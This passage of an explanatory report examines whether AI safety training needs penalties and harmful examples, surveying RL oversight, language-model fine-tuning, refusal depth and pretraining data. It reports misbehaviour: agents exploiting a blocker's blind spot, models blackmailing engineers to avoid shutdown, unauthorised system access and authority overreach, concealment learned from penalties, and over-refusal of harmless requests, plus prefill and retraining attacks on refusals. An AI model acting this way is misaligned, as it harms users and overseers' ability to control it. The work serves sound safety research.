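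The researchers tested this on Atari games. In *Pong*, they counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle went near the bottom of the screen. This carries no penalty in the ordinary game, so it is a fair stand-in for the passer-by whose injury doesn't reduce the robot's reward. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With blocking, there were none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*.

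Penalties alone did much worse. Agents that received the same penalties but were not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes, even in games where the penalty was larger than anything they could win. In *Pong* this happened because they forgot, as did the agents that Lipton and colleagues studied. Even the blocked agent kept trying the forbidden move about once every hundred episodes, and it stopped only when the researchers turned off learning and made it always pick its most likely action. The blocked agent would therefore have done harm without the program that blocked it.

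*Road Runner* was harder. Oversight cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but an early version failed completely. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying an easy level. After 16 million frames, it found a corner of the screen where the blocking program didn't recognise the danger, and waited there to be killed. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

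The main obstacle is the human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for every one that shows a catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes the blocking program needs to see. For *Pong* this was $0.8 \times 166 \times 120$ seconds, or about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoided the danger would attempt it perhaps once in 100,000 observations, and the same calculation then gives about 110 days. The safer the agent is to begin with, the longer someone has to watch it to train the safeguard.

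Researchers have developed this approach further since 2025, for example in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025). *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which treats a person's intervention as a negative reward. The person's correction doesn't have to be especially good, because the method learns from the interruption itself. In the paper's own system, a second learning agent does most of the supervision, deciding when to step in, what to do instead and when to give control back, with a person as the last resort.

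### Inheriting an aversion

Rats avoid a compound in the urine of meat-eating animals without ever having met a predator. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, tried to give a program an instinct of this kind. Their agent has two neural networks. One learns during the agent's lifetime. The other, the instinct, changes only between generations, and it can override the first by mixing in an action of its own:

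$$a = s\,a_{\text{learned}} + (1-s)\,a_{\text{instinct}}$$

Suppose the learned network outputs a step of 0.08 towards a hazard, while the instinct outputs a step of 0.1 away from it and sets $s$ to 0.1. The agent then moves $0.1 \times 0.08 - 0.9 \times 0.1$, or about 0.08 away from the hazard.

Each generation had 480 agents, which had to find hidden goals on a map with four hazardous zones. Agents lost 10 points for every step in a zone, and the best tenth became the parents of the next generation. An evolved agent then had about 40 attempts to learn the way to a goal. It spent an average of 0.05 steps in the hazards, compared with 75.9 for an agent that started from nothing.

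Switching off the instinct raised the figure to 8.6. Keeping the instinct but giving the agent a random learned network raised it to 33.4, so the instinct alone wasn't enough to keep the agent safe. Agents that had evolved without an instinct network were just as safe, at 0.03 steps, but much worse at reaching the goals, so the instinct mainly helped agents reach the goals safely.

The evolved agent may never receive a penalty in its lifetime, but its ancestors received many. Only the best agents had offspring, so those that failed shaped it only by leaving no descendants, much as the deleted falls shaped the hopping robot. The hazards also stayed in the same places throughout. An inherited aversion protects against the hazards that eliminated earlier lines, but the agent would be unprepared for a new kind of danger.

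### Has the negative signal only moved?

A sceptic could object that all these methods still rely on someone else to supply the negative information, and for the machine experiments that is accurate. The user's "unsafe" label, the simulator's record of contact, the person's block and the 10 points per step are all negative signals that the researchers deliberately included. The experiments also give some evidence that the signal is needed. Atari agents with neither blocks nor penalties caused thousands of catastrophes, and the running robot did badly when it was cautious about low rewards but had no catastrophe labels. This doesn't prove that a negative signal is indispensable, because some other source of caution might have worked better.

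People can recognize a harm before anyone has suffered it. The contractors who watched the arena clips could mark the edge as dangerous without anyone having fallen off it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of chemists, who know to avoid certain substances although no human has ever been exposed to them. The chemists are reasoning from other poisonings, so their knowledge probably depends on someone's bad experience, though not necessarily their own or with the same substance. Text that describes harm could pass on the same kind of knowledge.

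Moving the signal also means that people have to do more of the work. In the arena, ReQueST cut the number of falls by a factor of 3 to 20, but it took 170 hours of contractors' time. When the agent harms others without being affected itself, moving the signal may be the only way for the agent to get it. A person who watches a clip of the delivery robot knocking somebody over can immediately mark it as bad.

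The robot then depends on what that person notices, just as an agent with a mentor does. Rahtz and colleagues' method assumes that people can recognise an unsafe state when they see one, but the researchers expect that future systems may tamper with their own rewards in ways people can't recognise. Showing people more clips would not help with that.

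## Must a language model be penalised for bad answers?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one. It learns these probabilities in *pretraining*, by predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text. Pretraining teaches the model to write fluently but not to avoid harm, so without further training it may continue instructions for burglary as readily as a recipe. Developers therefore train it further, and have tried using only good answers, only bad answers, and both.

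### Two routes after pretraining

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Training raises the probability of each token in a good answer, given the tokens before it. This requires no bad answers, so it is a form of positive-only training.

The other route also makes bad answers less likely. Developers can train the model on pairs of answers to the same question, teaching it to favour the one people preferred over the one they rejected. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a person or a program scores them. As with the delivery robot's rewards, a below-average score usually works as a penalty even if it is positive.

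### What one reward or penalty does

The model's probabilities come from scores. Raising one token's score raises its probability and lowers all the others. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive how the scores move after a single reward or penalty. Suppose the model picks option $y$, which has probability $\pi_y$, and receives a reward $R$ of +1 or −1. The score of $y$ changes in proportion to

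$$R\,\pi_y\,(1-\pi_y)$$

and the score of every other option $v$ changes in proportion to

$$-R\,\pi_v\,\pi_y$$

The rule applies to tokens, but whole answers make an easier example. Suppose the model has three possible answers to a question: a good one with probability 0.5, a neutral one with probability 0.3 and a harmful one with probability 0.2.

| | Good (0.5) | Neutral (0.3) | Harmful (0.2) |
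|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the good answer | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Penalise the harmful answer | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.16 |

Rewarding the good answer makes the harmful one less likely without any penalty. If the scores move by exactly these amounts, the harmful answer's probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.167, close to the 0.164 that the penalty would produce. But the reward lowers the neutral answer's probability even more. Before training, the model gave 67 harmful answers for every 100 neutral ones. After the reward it gives 70, and after the penalty about 54. Rewarding the best answer therefore doesn't train the model to favour a neutral answer over a harmful one, which matters when it can't find the best answer.

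A penalty has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't specify what the model should do instead. Penalising one answer raises the scores of the others in proportion to how likely they already were. If one harmful answer had a probability of 0.5, another harmful answer 0.3 and a refusal 0.2, penalising the first would raise the other harmful answer's score by 0.15 and the refusal's by 0.10.

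In reinforcement learning, a model is penalised for a harmful answer only if it samples that answer during training. Suppose the model would give a harmful answer to some question once in 1,000 times, and it writes 500 answers to that question during training. There is a 61 per cent chance that the harmful answer never appears. If people then ask the question a million times, the model will give the harmful answer about 1,000 times. The program that Zhu and colleagues used divides each update by the answer's earlier probability, which strengthens penalties for rare answers but has no effect on an answer that doesn't appear.

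The same applies to actions that the model has no chance to take in its training tasks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. A request for a recipe gives a model no opportunity for blackmail, so training on such requests would not penalise it.

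### Penalties alone in mathematics

Zhu and colleagues trained a language model on 7,500 mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. One version learned only from its correct answers, which scored +1, and another only from its wrong ones, which scored −1. They compared both with PPO and GRPO, two standard methods that use correct and wrong answers together. They then measured how often each version solved new problems in one try, and how often at least one of 256 tries was right.

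| Training | Solved in one try (%) | Solved in 256 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |

The model trained only with penalties almost matched the standard methods on the first try and beat them over 256 tries. Training only with rewards also improved first-try results, but it made the model's answers less varied, and the model could no longer solve some problems that the untrained model would eventually have got right. On a harder set of competition problems, the rewards-only model did best on the first try, solving 11.6 per cent against 10.0 for the penalties-only model, but over 256 tries it solved 43.3 per cent and the penalties-only model solved 53.3. With a second model, training only with rewards brought no improvement, while training only with penalties did as well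 as GRPO, one of the standard methods.

The update rule helps to explain this. Rewarding an answer lowers the probability of every other answer, including other correct ones. Penalising an answer spreads its probability over the alternatives, and the effect stops once the model no longer makes the mistake. A penalty also barely changes tokens the model is almost sure of. A token with a probability of 0.99 moves by only about 0.01, so penalising a wrong answer written in good English doesn't ruin the model's grammar.

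With penalties alone, however, the model's performance declined after hundreds of training steps. A mixture that weighted rewards a tenth as much as penalties avoided this decline and matched the best first-try result.

These results concern reasoning and may not carry over to safety. The model could already solve most of the problems before training, so when a penalty ruled out one answer, the next most likely answer was often correct. Variety also helps in mathematics, where one right answer in 256 tries may be enough, but even one harmful answer in that many tries may be too many for safety. A model that gives a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of giving at least one in 256 tries.

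Later work on mathematics supports using wrong answers but suggests that some are much more useful than others. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) further trained a model that had already learned from a large set of worked solutions. Training on correct answers alone lowered its score on one competition by 7.5 per cent, and every method that also used wrong answers scored higher than this. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen many of the questions, so the drop may be due more to repetition than to the lack of wrong answers.

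Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained one model to write wrong solutions that looked right, then trained other models to reject them. Of the kinds of wrong answer they tried, only these improved all three models beyond what reinforcement learning had achieved. For one model the average gain was about 2 per cent. Ordinary wrong answers didn't help consistently, perhaps because a heavily trained model seldom makes obvious mistakes. If the same is true of safety, rejecting a crude insult would teach a model less than rejecting polite medical advice containing a dangerous dose.

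### Penalties alone in safety training

In one of the more direct tests on safety, *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model could become less harmful if people labelled only bad answers. They started with Alpaca, a small model that could already follow instructions, and about 14,000 questions, each with one answer people had preferred as less harmful and one they had rejected. After training the model, they used a separate program to score how harmful its new answers were, with lower scores for safer ones. They also gave each version of the model a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

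| Training | Harmfulness | Knowledge test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | 38.6 |
| Simple penalties on rejected answers | 1.21 | 38.6 |
| Imitating preferred answers | −0.35 | 33.2 |
| Preferred and rejected answers in pairs | −1.02 | 38.6 |
| Imitating the model's own answers, written under moral instructions | −1.44 | 27.0 |
| D2O | −4.27 | 38.7 |

Simple penalties barely helped. Imitating the preferred answers worked better, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers worked better still, without lowering the knowledge score. This comparison uses the same questions and labels, so it is fairly good evidence that rejected answers improve training beyond what preferred answers achieve alone.

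This result doesn't show that penalties are necessary, because a model trained only to imitate good answers was less harmful than one trained on pairs of human-preferred and rejected answers. The model had written those good answers itself, after being instructed to behave morally. The human-preferred answers were poorer examples. Duan and colleagues found that some were toxic and many were hardly less harmful than the rejected ones, since people had chosen the better of two answers and sometimes both were bad. However, the model that imitated its own answers lost much of its general knowledge.

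The researchers' own method, D2O, discards the human-preferred answers and keeps the rejected ones. For each question, the model also writes 11 answers of its own under various instructions, including moral ones. Training raises the probability of these answers as a group and lowers that of the rejected one. The self-written answers give the model something to move towards and stop it from losing the ability to write sensible text. Averaging over 11 of them also limits the damage from any one bad answer.

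D2O needs human labels only for bad answers, but without the moral instructions its harmfulness score was 1.09, barely better than no training. The method therefore also depends on what the model had already learned about moral behaviour. When the researchers instead removed the self-written answers and used a penalty that fades as the rejected answer becomes less likely, the score was −0.91. This is close to the result for pairs, so penalties alone can reduce harm if something limits them.

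These results come from a small model of an earlier generation. The program that scored harmfulness had also learned from data closely related to the training data, so it may have missed the same harms as the labellers. Two people compared answers to 200 questions without knowing which model had written them, and they also rated D2O's answers the least harmful, which makes the ranking more believable.

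Training a model to do something narrow and bad, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, a 2026 post by OpenAI, tests whether good behaviour can spread in the same way. The researchers used a small amount of reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. According to gentic.news, the model improved on 44 of 53 safety tests, and training on health questions improved its behaviour in other areas. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach good conduct without listing every kind of bad conduct. But reinforcement learning normally gives some answers lower scores than others, so the study doesn't test training without negative signals.

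### Learning to recover from a bad start

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) describe a serious case of harmful behaviour that safety training failed to reach. They compared models before and after safety training and found that the two versions differed mostly in the first few tokens of an answer. One trained model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, began 96 per cent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such openings prevented most harmful answers even without safety training. The untrained version of the model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

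The reverse also worked when the researchers wrote the beginning of a harmful answer for the safety-trained model, as some systems let users do. Given the first five tokens, the model produced a harmful continuation 42 per cent of the time. Given 40 tokens, it did so 57 per cent of the time.

Suppose $h_1$ is the first token of a harmful answer and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. The model's probability of writing the whole answer is

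$$\pi(h_1) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid h_1)$$

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it starts one multiplied by the probability that it finishes one it has started. Safety training can reduce this product to zero by reducing only the first probability, leaving a model that would always finish a harmful answer if it started one. Reinforcement learning seldom corrects this, because a model that always begins with a refusal never writes the rest of the harmful answer and so is never penalised for it. Imitation doesn't normally correct it either, since people don't write examples in which someone begins to explain how to build a bomb and then refuses.

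Qi and colleagues trained a model to refuse even after it had started a harmful answer. They made the training examples artificially by taking 256 harmful requests and inserting up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. In half of the training cases, the refusal came at the start as usual. They also included harmless requests with the model's normal answers so that it wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

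| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

The training contains no penalty. The model learns to imitate the refusal, and the harmful beginning is only the context it responds to. This is like placing the delivery robot on the top step and showing it how to back away, so that it learns good behaviour from a bad situation. Good answers to ordinary questions wouldn't include such situations, just as recordings of careful porters wouldn't show anyone recovering from a stumble on the stairs.

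The experiment doesn't show that imitation can replace penalties altogether, because the model had already had other kinds of safety training. Recovery training also helped less against another attack, in which a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply. On one set of requests, it only halved that attack's success rate, from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent. Someone who can retrain the model can also still undo its safety training. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the original model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent.

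Other researchers have built on the idea. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes a method called resetting, in which the model can write a special marker that discards its answer so far and starts again. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model often has the information it needs to stop. Partway through an answer, the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn in a conversation. At that marker, the model's internal activity distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones much more clearly than at the ordinary words nearby, and the distinction grew clearer as the answer went on. The model seems to detect that its answer is harmful without using that information to stop. If so, better training might need to teach it when to act on what it detects rather than show it more kinds of harm.

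### Refusing harmless requests

The same adjustable numbers inside a model affect its answers to "How do I break into a house?" and "How do I get into my own house without a key?", so training it to refuse the first request may also teach it to refuse the second. Because most requests are harmless, mistaken refusals can outnumber correct ones even when the model rarely refuses a harmless request. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful, and a model refuses 99 per cent of those and 3 per cent of the rest. It refuses about 10 harmful requests and 30 harmless ones, so about three quarters of its refusals are mistakes.

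Duan and colleagues warn of this kind of over-correction, and their least harmful version of Alpaca was also somewhat less helpful than the untrained one. With a different model, they replaced some of the model's own answers with better ones that a stronger model had checked. Helpfulness improved a good deal, from −2.16 to 0.78 on their scale, while harmfulness hardly changed. The model seems to have learned what to avoid from the rejected answers and what to do instead from the good ones.

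Developers can penalise unnecessary refusals too, so over-refusal isn't an argument against penalties in general. But someone has to decide which refusals are unnecessary, and reasonable people will disagree about questions on drugs or weapons.

A project by Redwood Research shows how a system can satisfy a safety rule and still be useless. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes how the researchers trained a program to recognise violence in fan fiction, then used it to choose non-violent continuations of stories. In one scene with a nuclear bomb, the only continuation that passed was an author's note about writing fan fiction for the first time.

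The program also missed violence in unfamiliar forms. Redwood paid people to find clearly violent passages that the program rated as safe, and trained it on 6,000 of them. Finding such a passage took a person 13 minutes on average before this training and 26 minutes afterwards, so thousands of labelled failures made new ones harder to find but didn't eliminate them. Redwood's researchers thought that more rounds of training or better examples might have worked. Some failures came from the program's poor understanding of the stories. In one, a timer ran out and the reader had to infer that a crate had crushed someone's legs.

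### Good text that goes down with the bad

When a long answer is wrong, many of its steps may still be right, but an ordinary penalty makes all of them less likely. To measure how much good material wrong answers contain, Yang and colleagues trained one copy of a model to imitate 19,000 solutions with correct final answers and another copy to imitate 19,000 with wrong ones. The first scored 52.8 per cent on a mathematics competition and the second 41.7 per cent, while a standard version of the model without this training scored 10 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the right and wrong solutions had in common, such as checking a result or trying a second approach. Yang and colleagues propose using other models to judge each step, so that training can penalise only the mistakes.

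Safety training could have the same problem. An answer about medicines may contain nine accurate sentences and one that recommends a fatal dose, and penalising the whole answer would discourage the accurate sentences too.

Training on pairs can also lower the probability of the good answer itself. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), increases the difference

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_r(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_r(y_l)}$$

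where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\pi_r$ gives their probabilities before training. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected one by 90 per cent. The difference rises from 0 to $\log 0.5 - \log 0.1$, or about 1.6, so the method counts this as an improvement. The missing probability has gone to other answers that nobody has rated, and some of those may be harmful. Combining pairs with imitation of the preferred answers would counteract this.

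### Learning from what the training forbids

A model may also remember the text it is penalised for. Suppose a model finds and exploits a security flaw in its developer's software. The developer can penalise the behaviour, but the penalised example describes the flaw. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tested whether a model could learn such information and use it elsewhere.

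He used made-up passwords of 16 tokens, with 26 possibilities for each token. A small model first learned to avoid certain passwords when the word "regular" came before them. It then learned to produce 95 per cent of those passwords after the word "reverse". The other 5 per cent appeared only in examples that trained the model to avoid them, yet after "reverse" the model made each of their tokens about 13 per cent more likely than chance. It had learned these passwords in order to avoid them, and it extended the general pattern of reversal to them.

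The effect was statistically reliable but tiny. Chance is 1 in 26, or 3.8 per cent, so an increase of 13 per cent brings it to only about 4.3 per cent, and Roger measured this at the point in training when the effect was largest. It appeared in only some models, and only when he froze half of the network during part of the training and used the two prefixes. This disproves the assumption that a model can never produce text that appeared only in penalised examples, but it gives little reason to think that the problem is common. Developers can reduce the risk by removing real passwords and working attack code from the examples they penalise.

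Penalising a model for misconduct that people detect can also teach it to conceal misconduct. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* describes this risk for training that grades a model's written reasoning.

### What newer models still do

Developers now worry about models' actions as well as their answers, because models run programs and use the internet on people's behalf. A model may overstep its instructions to finish a task, for example by deleting files or entering a computer system without authorisation. Such actions, like the delivery robot's collisions with passers-by, may not reduce the model's reward, so reinforcement learning can make them more likely.

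Companies publish system cards that describe how they tested their new models, and these cards show large improvements. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test for destructive actions on live systems. The failure rate was 25 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. Anthropic was fairly confident that the severe misbehaviour of earlier versions came from trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, not from hidden goals.

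The next models didn't continue the trend on every measure. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic rates Mythos 5's behaviour as slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, and reports that Mythos 5 sometimes still acts recklessly or destructively in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, after a mistake in the set-up connected them to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. These cases show that training had not given the models a dependable aversion to breaking into other people's systems, but not how often the public versions would do such things, because the testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards in every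 case.

OpenAI had a similar experience in July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, and it lists stronger alignment training among the changes it made. It also designed a test of whether a model will exceed its authority to complete a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's results, reported by Fast Company Middle East, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48.2 per cent of cases, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. Like the robot's clean record, a score of zero doesn't rule out a small risk.

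It isn't possible to say how much of this improvement came from penalties. OpenAI credits changes ranging from its pretraining text to how it graded the model in reinforcement learning, and it hasn't published a version of Astra trained without low grades for comparison. Besides training, the company runs separate programs that can stop a model's unauthorised actions, though these sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

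## Must a language model have read about harm in order to avoid it?

Developers train a language model with rewards, penalties and good examples after pretraining, when it has already read about many insults, crimes and killer robots. This reading teaches the model what harm is. It may also make the model more inclined to cause harm, because learning to predict insults also teaches it to write them.

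Knowing about harm is different from being disposed to cause it. A pharmacist knows which doses kill and doesn't poison anyone. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also describes this gap in language models, which can seem to detect that an answer is harmful but keep writing it. Ignorance isn't always safe either, because a model that had never read that bleach and ammonia give off toxic gas couldn't tell anyone how to make it, but also couldn't warn someone about to clean a bathroom with both.

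Developers can leave harmful text in the pretraining data, remove it, rewrite it or label it. The results of these approaches seem to contradict each other, partly because researchers have studied different kinds of harm.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of Olmo-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Every version's training data included the same 20 billion or so tokens of filtered web text. They added 4chan posts in proportions from 0 to 25 per cent, treating the anonymous forum's content as almost entirely toxic. They trained each version twice, from different random starting points.

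The researchers measured toxicity by having each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of texts about minorities and other groups. An automatic rater scored the continuations from 0 to 100. They also tried to make the models less toxic by *steering*. To steer a model, they found a direction in its internal activity that separates toxic text from harmless text, then pushed the activity away from the toxic side as the model wrote. Steering can damage a model's general ability, so they also measured how well each model predicted ordinary web text.

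| Treatment | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Prediction error, clean text only | Prediction error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text, but with any of the treatments it was less toxic. Once 4chan made up more than about 10 per cent of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again.

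The table overstates the advantage a little, because the same steering raised prediction error more in the model trained on 4chan data. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of that model and strong steering of the model trained without 4chan data, since their prediction errors are similar. Their toxicity scores are 8.2 and 19.8 respectively, which is still a large gap. But on a second set of prompts the scores are 14.3 and 13.3, so the advantage disappears. Weak steering worked better on the 4chan model for both sets of prompts, with almost no extra prediction error.

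Li and colleagues also tried ordinary further training. When the models imitated good answers, their toxicity scores were close, at 37.6 for the model whose training data included 4chan and 39.3 for the clean model. When they learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the 4chan model scored 27.5 and the clean model 38.9. The toxic text therefore helped much more when later training pushed the model away from rejected answers than when it only gave the model good answers to copy.

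### Why toxic text might make toxicity easier to remove

A network has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions for its activity to vary in, so some concepts have to share. Li and colleagues measure how much a concept shares by its *entanglement*:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction that represents concept $i$, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as one of them. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with religion, pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the direction for religion, and the model may write worse about churches. With an entanglement of 0.2, the same push moves it only 0.2 units along that direction.

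The researchers tested the idea on a tiny network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, those patterns were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of them, their entanglement fell towards the average of the others. By analogy, a model trained on almost no examples of abuse may represent abuse by a direction it mostly uses for something else.

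In the language models, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each *attention head*, a small component of the network. When 4chan made up 25 per cent of the training data, average accuracy rose by only about one point, but more heads were very accurate. Steering acts on the 30 most accurate heads, so their accuracy matters more than the average across all heads.

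A model can have a clear concept of toxicity without avoiding it. The researchers used texts that people had labelled as toxic or harmless to find the steering direction, and they chose whether to steer the model toward toxicity or away from it.

### Removing harmful text, or rewriting it

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared removing harmful text from training data with rewriting it. The researchers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. Every model then had the same chat training, which included examples of refusals, and all the models they compared refused nearly every harmful request. Because even harmless retraining can weaken a model's refusals, the researchers next trained the models briefly on school mathematics and tested them again.

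| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0 |

The rewritten texts kept the facts and explained what was wrong. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child why the picture is so painful. For the most harmful pages, the researchers wrote dialogues in which someone asks for help with something harmful and gets a refusal with reasons, then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

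Maini and colleagues think that the model trained on only the safest text did worse because it had not learned to respond to unsafe material. That is plausible, but the gap is only five percentage points. The larger improvements came from text that also demonstrated good behaviour, so knowing more about harm can't explain all of the improvement. The model could learn from the rewritten page that lynching happened and that it was wrong, without having to predict a page that presents it as a curiosity.

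O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, got much better results from removing training data. They wanted to keep models from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their stronger filter discarded the 8 to 9 per cent of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest and tested them on biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

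When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities. The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning the missing biology. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. This durability matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain.

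The filtered models lacked the facts but would still use them, answering well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A separate safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of such material prevented this, but no defence worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied a passage. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

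O'Brien and colleagues offer a speculative explanation for the conflict with the other studies. Dangerous biology consists of precise facts that appear in few documents, so a model can't work them out once those documents are gone. But a model can put together an insult from ordinary words without any expertise. Removing such documents should therefore work against dangerous knowledge but may not work against bad conduct. They did find that a filtered model from Maini and colleagues was not consistently harder to corrupt than an unfiltered one.

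### Stories about AI systems

A model may also learn how to behave from what people write about machines like it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text without most discussion of AI or fiction about villains such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well under pressure.

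They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. In one question, an AI has to design its successor and can make the new system loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own.

| What the model had read about AI | Bad choices, questions related to the invented documents (%) | Bad choices, other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
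| Most AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra stories of bad behaviour | 51 | 40 |
| Extra stories of good behaviour | 9 | 6 |

The model trained on extra bad stories chose the worse of two options about half the time, as it would have by guessing. This is weak evidence that such stories make a model malicious. The evidence that good stories help is much stronger, because the effect was large and carried over to questions that had no matching documents. Still, choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task, and the researchers trained each model only once.

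Chat training then narrowed the differences but did not remove them. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with ordinary reading chose badly 34 per cent of the time, and the one with extra stories about good behaviour did so 9 per cent of the time. The model with extra stories about bad behaviour now chose badly less often than the one with ordinary reading. Tice and colleagues suggest that the stories about bad behaviour may have made such behaviour easier for later training to target, much as Li and colleagues found with toxicity.

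That benefit depended on timing. When the researchers added the bad stories only near the end of pretraining, the harm from those stories persisted after chat training.

Many of the good stories described an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so the model read about the temptation and the reasons against it together. When the researchers included the good stories but removed ordinary AI discussion, the model did about as well as the one that had read both. For this kind of conduct, a model apparently doesn't need many real examples of bad AI behaviour, but it may still need descriptions of what to reject.

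Tice and colleagues found that the stories did not prevent all later damage, since models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour still misbehaved in other situations. A different type of document may do better. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat for reward and then misbehaved more widely. Documents that broke the association between this cheating and being bad, rather than showing a well-behaved AI, eliminated the wider misbehaviour.

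### Keeping bad text and labelling it

Labelling is meant to teach a model about bad text without making it write any. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a program to score each sentence or line of the training text. They put a "good" marker before those that reached a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learned to predict what follows each marker, and when it was used, it was given the "good" marker before it wrote.

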